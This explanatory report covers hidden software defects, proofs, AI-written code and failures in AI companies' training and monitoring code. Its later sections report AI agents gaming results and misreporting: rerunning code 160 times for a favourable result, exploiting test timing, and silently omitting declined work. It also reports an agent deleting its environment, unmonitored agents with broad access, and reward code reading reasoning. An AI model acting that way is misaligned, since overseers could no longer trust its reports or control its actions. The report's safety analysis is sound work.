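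After 52 weeks without a failure, the chance that the next week goes well is 53/54, or 98%. Under the same assumptions, the chance that the whole next year goes well is 53/105, or again about even. These estimates hold only if new versions resemble the earlier ones, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs or two ways of developing them are. If the company switches to a new AI model to write the code, its old record may be of little use.

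A company can keep more of its failure-free record by separating the parts of a system so that a change in one can't affect the others. It can also gather evidence faster by running more copies. On 10,000 machines with varied use, a week without failures gives an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 560,000 hours, but the company has to expose its users to each new version to get this evidence.

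### What a proof can replace

A proof can cover every possible input without running the code on any of them. For example, the line of C that reserves four bytes for each of *n* numbers computes a 32-bit total, which wraps around at 4,294,967,296. If the function rejects any *n* above 1,073,741,823, the total is at most 4 × 1,073,741,823 = 4,294,967,292. The total therefore cannot wrap around for any of the more than a billion values of *n* that the function accepts.

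Proofs about whole programs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 small programs that fuzzers use to test these libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that each program would exit normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code), for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

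OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains how this worked:

1. Software automatically turned the existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, precise statements of what must never happen.
2. Claude wrote proofs about the compiled programs, meaning the instructions that a RISC-V processor runs.
3. Rocq, a program that checks proofs, verified them.

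The proofs came to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program with 18,000 instructions. Along the way, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One of them, in a library for reading XML files called libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

The project still depended on human work, and its announcement has 15 authors. The specifications came from the libraries' existing tests, so nobody had to decide from scratch what to prove about each library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar effort for the x86 processors used in most PCs and servers, which combines leading AI models with expert human guidance.

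A program that changes every week needs a new proof for each version, but the company can check the proof before release instead of waiting for thousands of hours of failure-free use. Whether this is practical depends on how easily AI can redo the proofs.

### What stays unproved

A proof can only show that a program meets its specification, and the specification may be wrong or incomplete. Trying to prove that the function for renewing yearly plans never crashes would have exposed its leap-day defect. The repaired version returns 28 February and would pass. If the customer's contract promises 1 March, the function is still wrong even though it never crashes.

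Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such mistakes logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. They can be serious. One in OpenClaw caused no crash but let in anyone who changed their display name to an approved ID.

Stronger specifications are possible where somebody has already defined the right behaviour precisely. According to OpenNET, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, follows the published standard. Most business software has no such standard. An AI model could write a specification, but if a similar model also wrote the program, the specification and the program might contain the same misunderstanding.

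*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses a case in which the head of Claude Code had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of Anthropic's programs. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification services, consider this an excellent way to find bugs but don't think it establishes whether the code is correct. They think the hard part is now choosing the right specification and assumptions.

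A proof also applies to a mathematical model of the computer. Anthropic and Theorem's model leaves out programs with multiple threads, libraries that load while a program is running, and hardware faults. It also describes RISC-V processors, while most people run these libraries on other kinds, which use different compiled instructions. Working with compiled code does remove one source of doubt, as Leip explains, because the compiler can't introduce a mistake after the proof.

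The checking tools could be wrong too, though this is probably the smallest worry. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. The model of the processor and the software that produces the specifications also have to be right, which a proof checker can't establish.

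Engineers can test those parts in the ordinary way. In another part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it follows a formal description of the language. The team then compared it with the standard interpreter on 1.7 million random programs. The results matched 99.95% of the time, leaving roughly 850 differences. OpenNET says these were known edge cases, but they show that even a program proved to follow a formal description can behave differently from the one it is meant to match.

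Proofs and failure-free records therefore have to be used together. Suppose a program has run for 3,000 hours without failure, and a proof then rules out crashes. The upper limit on the rate of all other failures is still one per 1,000 hours, because the proof provides no evidence about them.

### Who needs such a low failure rate?

Most software doesn't need to be nearly this reliable. An online shop can tolerate a failure every 1,000 hours, and its owner can check that with a few months of use. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can usefully measure software reliability in at least one important kind of case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini agree that there is no fixed limit on the reliability that testing can show. It depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can do.

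Some safety systems are also easier to test because they rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system gets one input a month and engineers can test it ten times a second, it would need only about 16 days of testing to reach their target. Few real-time control systems get inputs that rarely.

Designers can also avoid relying on near-perfect software. In the early 1990s, British nuclear guidelines never allowed engineers to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure can support a claimed rate of one failure in 10,000 demands, and separate safety mechanisms have to provide the rest of the protection.

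The argument matters most when people can't add such protection, or when they claim far more than anyone has tested. *Design for validation* quotes an official at Britain's aviation regulator who admitted that the regulator could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, an aircraft it had certified. By 2011, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was required to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than for a similar system 20 years earlier. Supporting that claim would take three billion realistic test demands, and after every change to the software it would be unclear how many of them still counted.

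## What do hidden defects mean for organisations that automate their software work?

When an organisation automates its software work, checking and repairing code become the bottleneck. At one company that doubled its developers' output with AI, the number of changes without a written comment from a human reviewer roughly quadrupled. It didn't clearly need more follow-up fixes, but the test was too coarse to rule out a moderate increase. Reporters have linked several outages at Amazon to AI, but the public evidence doesn't establish that AI-written code caused any of them.

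### Where defects slip through

A change usually has to pass automated tests and a review before maintainers merge it, and then it reaches users in a release. Defects can get through at every step. An agent that misunderstands a task may write tests with the same misunderstanding, and a reviewer with too much to read may approve a change without looking closely.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how this process changed at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, then subtracts the change over the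 same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

Monthly output per active developer rose from 21 to 44 pull requests. Using AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first, rising to about 50% as developers used it more. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so He et al. can't tell how much of it AI caused.

The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the amount of code:

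| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing (early 2025 = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that people commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before. But four times as many changes got no human comment, and nine times as many got no human review. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

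### Did the extra changes need more fixes?

If weaker review had let many more defects through, developers should have had to undo or repair more of their work. But the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked how often a developer who had made a change opened a bug fix in the same project within seven days. This, however, happened 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes than after others, compared with a base rate of 45.5%.

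But busy developers open more pull requests of every kind. He and colleagues therefore used new features as a placebo, an outcome that defects should not affect. New features also became more common after AI-written changes, by 4.8 points. The study reports a difference of 0.3 points between the two increases (subtracting the published figures gives 0.5). With a p-value of 0.78, this difference could easily be due to chance.

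That p-value implies a 95% range of roughly −1.8 to +2.4 points. The test could therefore have missed a gap at this company as large as the 1.4 points that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found between agents and people in open-source projects.

The test also covered only the following one or two weeks. If defects stay hidden for 48 months on average, only about 1% surface within 14 days. He et al. reasonably conclude that there was no sudden drop in quality, but their result gives very little information about how many hidden defects the company accumulated.

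### Teams of agents that check less

Some organisations now give a task to a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found that such teams can check their work less than a single agent does. In one experiment, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose a balance.

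With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two less capable models. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation. A model's gap on one task is therefore a poor guide to its gap on another.

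An AI model then read the agents' records. Teams using Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to test the assembled program, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across all five models, statistically adjusting for these behaviours cut the single agents' lead from 24 points to four. The behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

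The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole program and put one agent in charge of meeting it, with permission to change any file. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 32 percentage points over an ordinary team. Putting an agent in charge without the specification added 26 points, mostly because the agent restored the missing checks. The specification alone added 15 points, but teams that had it did not test more or discover more harm, so it probably just made their choices more cautious. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

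Srinivasan and colleagues evaluated only Claude models, and a low score on these tasks can reflect a poor trade-off rather than a defect. But the lack of testing also matters for ordinary software, because some defects appear only when all the parts run together.

### Outages blamed on AI

In October 2025, a 15-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, traces the outage to a race condition (a defect that appears only when processes run in an unlucky order) that erased the network address of a database service. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Hall stresses that the published cause was not AI-written code.

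A smaller disruption followed in December. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working in. Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the event affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions. It then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Even if the newspaper's version is right, the harm came from an agent with too much access, not from a hidden defect in code that an agent wrote.

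The main dispute concerns Amazon's shopping site, which had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting about them. CNBC reported that a senior executive planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical systems.

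Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless called the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have limited the effect of the engineer's mistake. It also denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

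The public evidence therefore supports a link between AI advice and one incident, but doesn't establish that AI-written code was a cause of any. Some summaries claim more. For example, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, blames inadequate review of AI-generated code.

A Microsoft outage in November 2026 is a much clearer example of a latent defect. Woodruff (2026) reports in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft released a fix in July for the servers in front of its Microsoft 365 services. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up under a certain kind of load. The bug stayed hidden for more than three months, then took down Outlook for most of a day. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

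Even a confirmed case of AI-written code causing an outage would be little evidence of whether AI-written code is riskier. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes and its code is as good as people's, it will also write about 90% of the changes that cause outages. A useful comparison needs failures per change for both AI-written and human-written code, along with how much the code was used.

### When findings arrive faster than repairs

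Finding a defect makes software safer only if somebody repairs it. Repairs form a queue, and the queue grows whenever new findings arrive faster than developers can deal with them. In a simplified version of Faghani's notation, the queue stays stable in the short run if

**θ × k × λ × U < μ**

where U is the number of hidden defects, λ (lambda) is the share of them that ordinary searching finds each month, *k* is the speed-up from AI, θ (theta) is the share of findings that need a repair, and μ (mu) is the number of repairs developers can make in a month.

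The hypothetical company with 4,800 hidden defects finds 1/48 of them, or 100, each month. If 80 of those need a repair and its developers can make 200 repairs a month, they can keep up until AI speeds up discovery by a factor of 200 ÷ 80 = 2.5. If the company then adopts finders that catch another 10% of hidden defects each month, discovery is 5.8 times as fast, and 464 findings a month need repairs.

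The next table shows what happens if 100 new defects a month keep entering the code, and if AI-assisted development triples that to 300.

| Months after the finders start | Needing repair per month, 100 new defects | Waiting for repair | Needing repair per month, 300 new defects | Waiting for repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 464 | 0 | 464 | 0 |
| 6 | 266 | 920 | 348 | 1,200 |
| 12 | 170 | 990 | 293 | 1,900 |
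| 24 | 101 | 120 | 252 | 2,710 |

With 100 new defects a month, the queue peaks after about ten months and disappears after about 25, because the finders run out of old defects. With 300 new defects a month, the queue never stops growing. In the long run, findings arrive as fast as new defects enter, so 240 a month need repairs, but the developers can make only 200. Slower finders would only delay this problem.

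Faghani points out that when a team has more findings than it can sort, urgent ones can wait behind trivial ones. Meanwhile, attackers may find the same defects with similar tools.

In Faghani's simulations of networks with a few highly connected systems, doubling repair capacity reduced the final risk score to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% reduced it only to 0.83. Doing both reduced it to 0.62. Increasing repair capacity was therefore more effective in these simulations, although the paper's abstract suggests that weakening connections can work better than faster repair in such networks.

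### Failures that arrive together

An average failure rate doesn't show how bad the worst months can be. Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a defect that causes a failure about once in 100 months, for an average of ten failures a month across all of them. If the defects are unrelated, the worst month in ten years will typically have about 19 failures.

Now suppose the defects are copies of ten mistakes, with 100 organisations sharing each one, because a coding model repeats the same insecure code across projects. If a new attack or an unusual date triggers all the copies of a mistake at once, the average is still ten failures a month. But most months have none, and the worst month in ten years will almost certainly have at least 100. In general, if failures come in groups of equal size and the groups arrive independently,

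**variance of the monthly count = average count × group size**

When failures come in groups of 100, the number of failures typically varies ten times as much around the average as it would if they were independent. An organisation that plans its repair staff, backups or insurance around the average would be badly unprepared for one of these groups.

Shared services already cause simultaneous failures, as in the October AWS outage. None of the outages above came from a coding model repeating a mistake, so the risk that one will is still inferred from tests of newly written code. Repetition can also make mistakes easier to fix, because developers who recognise one copy can search for the others and often repair them all the same way.

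### Can AI review and repair keep up?

There is a good case that AI removes more defects than it adds. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source projects, each with a bug that people had found, half of them before merging and half only after. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only after, at an average cost of about $3 per change. It caught 71.9% overall, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier.

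People and Claude Opus 5 together would have missed about 18% of the bugs (catching 82.1%), compared with the 50% that people missed alone. If a company tripled its output, kept its human review as thorough as before and added this AI reviewer, it would release only about 7% more bugs than before. With the AI reviewer alone, it would release about 69% more. Both estimates assume that each change contains as many bugs as before.

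The second estimate may be closer to practice, since written human comments became much rarer at the company with the output mandate. The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has found yet. On 800 changes from a large company's private code, performance fell by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs required knowledge of the surrounding project.

Searching existing code can make up for some of what reviewers miss. In the hypothetical company, if the inflow of hidden defects triples, AI finders would have to catch about 4% of the stock each month to keep its long-run size unchanged. The earlier estimates of this rate ran from 0.8% to 30%, so with AI the stock could plausibly shrink or grow.

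Repair has to speed up as well. If AI doubled the hypothetical company's capacity to 400 repairs a month, the queue would peak at about 80, even with 300 new defects a month. An organisation could therefore end up with safer software than before if it uses AI throughout the process, but probably not if it uses AI mainly to write more code.

### What organisations can do

Human reviewers should concentrate on code that rarely runs but could do great harm, because ordinary use is slow to expose its defects. Suppose a defect causes a failure once in 1,000 hours of use. In a payment page that gets 10,000 hours of use a month, it will surface within days. In a program for restoring backups that runs for one hour a month, it would take about 83 years on average, unless an emergency triggers it first.

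Smaller changes would help too. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers miss more bugs in large changes and in changes that mix several kinds of file. They also miss more bugs that can't be seen from the changed lines alone, which is a good reason to have people who know the project review such changes.

Gradual release limits how many users a failure affects, but doesn't change the number of defects. If a company first releases a change to 100 machines for a day, it gets 2,400 hours of use. That will almost certainly expose a defect that causes a failure every 100 hours, but has only a 2.4% chance of exposing one that does so every 100,000 hours. Such a trial probably wouldn't have caught Microsoft's bug, which survived months of worldwide use.

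Random audits mainly make the forecast more precise. Suppose experts closely inspect 200 randomly chosen changes after merging and find serious defects in six. The estimated defect rate is then 3%, with a 95% range of 1.1–6.4%. Inspecting 1,000 changes and finding serious defects in 30 would narrow the range to 2.0–4.3%. The auditors should use different methods from the usual reviewers, or both may miss the same defects. One option is to combine AI with automated reasoning, which uses logic to work out what a program can do. *Project C2* (Brooker, 2026) describes an AWS system of this kind that finds rare bugs leading models miss, though this is the company's own announcement.

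With records of authorship, organisations can compare failure rates and find other code that may contain the same mistake. The records should identify the model and version, as well as who or what reviewed the change. A simple "AI-written" label isn't enough. At the company studied by He and colleagues, 36 of the 113 developers with no recorded use of the two main AI tools had still submitted changes labelled as AI-written.

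Removing unused code reduces the number of hidden defects but hardly changes the failure rate in ordinary use. The main benefit is security, since an attacker may be able to reach a forgotten feature that customers never use. Developers should test each removal like any other change, because another part of the program may still depend on the code.

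## What do hidden defects in AI companies' own code mean for AI safety?

The main danger is that a hidden defect can make a model look safer than it is. AI companies train, test and monitor their models with their own code, which often keeps running without any visible sign of failure when it goes wrong. Anthropic has disclosed several such errors, including a gap in its safety filters that lasted eleven months and made a published risk assessment too favourable. In principle, defects could also multiply from one generation of models to the next, but the published cases don't show this.

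### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. This figure counts lines of production code attributed to Claude in company records. The true share could be higher, because the records have gaps and some of the other lines came from automatic tools, not people. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026 (金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026)).

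"Contributions" may cover more than merged lines. Anthropic's leaders had earlier claimed that AI wrote 90% of the company's code, on a count that included scripts and experimental code. The AI safety group Redwood Research disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which put AI's share of merged lines in autumn 2025 closer to 50%.

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. For the third quarter, the filing gives more than 45 times as much per engineer, though part of that jump may come from a change in what the company counts. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the number of lines still matters for estimating defects, even if many of them are of little use.

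Claude does a smaller share of the research. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The company sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own.

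METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

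### Why these defects are hard to notice

Ordinary defects often surface because a program crashes or gives an obviously wrong answer. Defects in the code that builds and checks AI models may do neither:

- A training run with a bug still produces a working model. The model may be worse than it should be, but nobody has a correct version to compare it with.
- An evaluation (a set of tests for a model) still produces a score if it has a bug.
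- A monitor that stops working raises no alarms, which is also what happens on a quiet day.

In all three cases the code has failed, but nobody recognises the failure. Heavy use therefore doesn't necessarily make the defect surface.

Random variation can hide a small error in a score. Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of a 500-question test, and then a bug ruins 0.8% of its answers. The expected score falls to 79.4%, but chance alone typically moves the score by 1.8 points. Researchers are also more likely to investigate a surprising score than one they expected. If they expect a model to be safe, a bug that makes it look safe will probably last longer than one that makes it look dangerous.

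The checks meant to prevent the worst outcomes should rarely be triggered, so ordinary use hardly tests them. In August 2026, Anthropic's real-time monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions by its agents, or almost 700 a day. If the whole system failed, the lack of blocks would be suspicious within about six minutes. But a monitor for something that happens once a year would have to go three years without detecting anything before anyone could be 95% confident that it was broken. This is the same rule of three that limits what we can conclude from a failure-free run.

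Partial failures are also hard to detect. If the monitoring system missed 1% of agents, the daily number of blocked actions would fall by about seven, but that number already varies by about 26 by chance. Developers could look for such gaps by planting harmless actions that the monitor should block. About 300 planted actions, spread randomly across all the agents, would have a 95% chance of exposing a 1% gap.

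### Three bugs in Claude's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Cause | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers meant for very long inputs | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and to 16% in the worst hour |
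| Wrong settings on some servers | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code |
| New code triggered a latent defect in a compiler | 25 or 26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | The most likely next word sometimes disappeared from the choices |

The routing error shows that exposure to a defect can change without any change to the faulty code. On 29 August, engineers made a routine adjustment to how they spread requests across servers. This sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and within two days the share of requests affected had risen twentyfold.

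The compiler defect had been hidden for much longer. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also hidden a second defect, in a function that quickly picks out the most likely words. This function sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. The defect could appear or disappear when engineers turned on their debugging tools.

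Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but the company couldn't at first distinguish their complaints from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could inspect.

The postmortem shows that even a product with millions of users can have a serious defect for a month, though it doesn't specify whether a person or an AI model wrote the faulty code. The code that trains and tests models has far fewer users and no customers to complain about defects.

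### Reward code that could read the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this *chain of thought* for signs that a model intends to misbehave. During training, code called the *reward function* scores each attempt, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. If the reward function has access to the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good. Developers could then lose the warning signs while the bad behaviour remains.

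Anthropic made this mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same technical error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes for Opus 4.6. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed another case, in which it estimated that reasoning leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

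Redwood Research guesses that several teams built training environments separately and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. Its account doesn't identify what exposed the error or whether AI wrote the code.

A simple audit would probably have found the larger errors. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward function. The next table gives the chance that such a sample contains at least one affected episode.

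| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 2.7% | 94% | 110 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 30,000 |

The auditor also has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. An automatic test could avoid that problem by changing only the reasoning in an episode and checking whether the score changes.

It's uncertain how much harm these errors did. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but mainly for reasons other than these errors. It also notes that Anthropic's risk assessment didn't rely much on reading the models' reasoning. The larger concern is that a company could make a similar mistake with a safeguard it does rely on.

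Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) accepts part of this criticism. The company had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It didn't think they posed significant risks for that model, but wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable ones. Anthropic checks its training environments for faults before using them and has fixed many that way. But it hasn't measured how well the check works, and it knows some faulty environments got through.

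That assessment covers harmful actions by a model and explicitly leaves out "honest mistakes". Methods for estimating hidden defects, by contrast, assume that defects are accidental, so the methods would fail if a person or a model hid defects on purpose.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

The clearest case of a safeguard failing silently involved filters that detect help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were missing from the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. The gap lasted eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

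That is about 400,000 chats a day, so low use doesn't explain why the gap lasted so long. Each chat worked normally without the filters, and the contractor would have seen no sign in it that they were off. The cause also seems to have been an omission, and a reviewer who reads only the existing code can easily miss a check that nobody added. Anthropic's first risk report, published in February 2026 while the gap was still open, didn't cover these platforms as a source of risk.

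Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, partly because most of the chats were short. But it changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it now sees an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That is reasonable, because checks that missed a gap this large for eleven months are probably missing smaller ones too.

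The August risk report disclosed other failures. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour, and unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources. Some of these may be mistakes in procedure rather than code, but they have the same effect on a safety assessment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes some remedies. The company has extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

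Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and human reviewers see only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A defect in the code that ranks the transcripts could therefore keep a serious case from reaching them. The reviewers might not notice, because they would still get their usual 50 or so cases.

### When models report on their own work

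As agents take on longer tasks, people increasingly rely on the agents' summaries instead of checking each step. If a summary leaves out a defect that the agent found, that defect can stay hidden.

Benzinga describes a case like this from Anthropic's August risk report. Agents declined to do parts of a task, and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. Someone would presumably have noticed sooner if the agents had clearly reported what they left out. In a long training project, other work could come to depend on the missing parts in that time.

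Models can also make a result look better than it is. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of that model's system card (a company's report on a model's tests and risks), reports that the model once ran identical code about 160 times in search of a favourable result. If a program's speed varies randomly by about 2% from run to run, the best of 160 runs will typically look about 5% faster than average, even though nothing has improved. Someone who reads only the best result would conclude that the change worked.

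In other evaluations, the model exploited the way a test measured time, or information from the test set leaked into its work. The resulting scores overstate what the model can do. If the same problems occurred when a model tested a safety measure, the measure could look effective when it wasn't.

Incomplete reports can also distort the measures that companies use to judge AI's work. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model grades the sessions, counting one as a success only if the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. If an agent leaves a problem out of its report and neither the user nor the grader notices, the session will count as a success. The rise is so large that such omissions probably don't explain all of it, but the 76% may be somewhat too high.

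The best protection is to compare each summary with a complete log that the agent can't edit. For an experiment, the log should include every run, so a reader can see whether the reported result was typical or the best of 160.

### Could defects multiply from one model to the next?

The argument that defects could build up over generations of models has five premises:

1. AI writes most of the code that a company uses to train, test and monitor its next model.
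2. Some of this code contains defects that change how the next model behaves or hide its faults.
3. Because of these defects, the next model writes worse code or misses more defects in review.
4. That model writes and reviews much of the code for its successor.
5. Each generation adds defects faster than people and tools remove them.

The first and fourth premises are plausible for Anthropic, which reports that Claude writes most of the company's code and that an automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change before it can be merged. In tests on other code, models found some of their own mistakes, but repeated searches by the same model tended to miss the same defects. The errors in the reward code support the second premise, although nobody has shown that AI introduced them.

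The third premise is the weakest. Redwood Research suggests that a fault, such as a habit of hiding reasoning, could pass between models if developers use one model's reasoning as a starting point for training another. *When AI builds itself* raises a similar possibility, that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors. Both describe only what might happen, and a model that hides some of its reasoning isn't necessarily a worse programmer, though people will find it harder to check.

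The fifth premise depends on a race between two rates. Let U be the number of hidden defects in the code that a company uses to build and check its models. In each generation, people and tools remove a share *c* of them, and *h* new ones enter for ordinary reasons. Each existing defect also causes an average of *f* more by making the next model worse at its job. Then

**next U = (1 − c + f) × U + h**

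If *f* is smaller than *c*, the number of hidden defects settles at h ÷ (c − f). If *f* equals or exceeds *c*, the number grows without limit. Suppose a company starts with 200 hidden defects, and each generation it removes half and adds 100 for ordinary reasons.

| Generation | f = 0 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1 | 200 | 250 | 320 |
| 5 | 200 | 353 | 933 |
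| 10 | 200 | 389 | 2,112 |
| Long run | 200 | 400 | No limit |

Weak feedback can therefore double the number of hidden defects without making it grow indefinitely. Unlimited growth in this example would require every two hidden defects to cause at least one more in each generation, which seems high for an average defect. The routing error in Claude's servers, for instance, probably had no effect on how well the next model programmed. If defects multiply, the most likely cause is a few serious ones in training data or reward code, since they could affect everything the next model writes.

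The main counterargument is that better models also find more defects, which raises *c*. If the company in the example removed 80% of its hidden defects in each generation instead of half, the number would settle at 500 even with *f* = 0.6. Some evidence supports this counterargument. Anthropic found that its Claude reviewer would have caught, before release, about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this work would have taken a person four years. AI reviewers also improved quickly in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

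But this evidence comes mostly from ordinary software, where people had already noticed something was wrong. An evaluation that gives slightly wrong scores may never cause an incident, so it wouldn't appear among the bugs Anthropic used to test its reviewer. The volume of code matters too. If each engineer now produces 45 times as much code as in 2024, with the same number of defects per line, a reviewer that catches a third of the defects still leaves 30 times as many per engineer as there were in 2024.

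Faster development also leaves less time for defects to surface through use. If AI halves the time between generations, a defect that would typically stay hidden for years is about half as likely to surface during each generation. Reviewers and tools then have to find more defects per generation to keep *c* the same.

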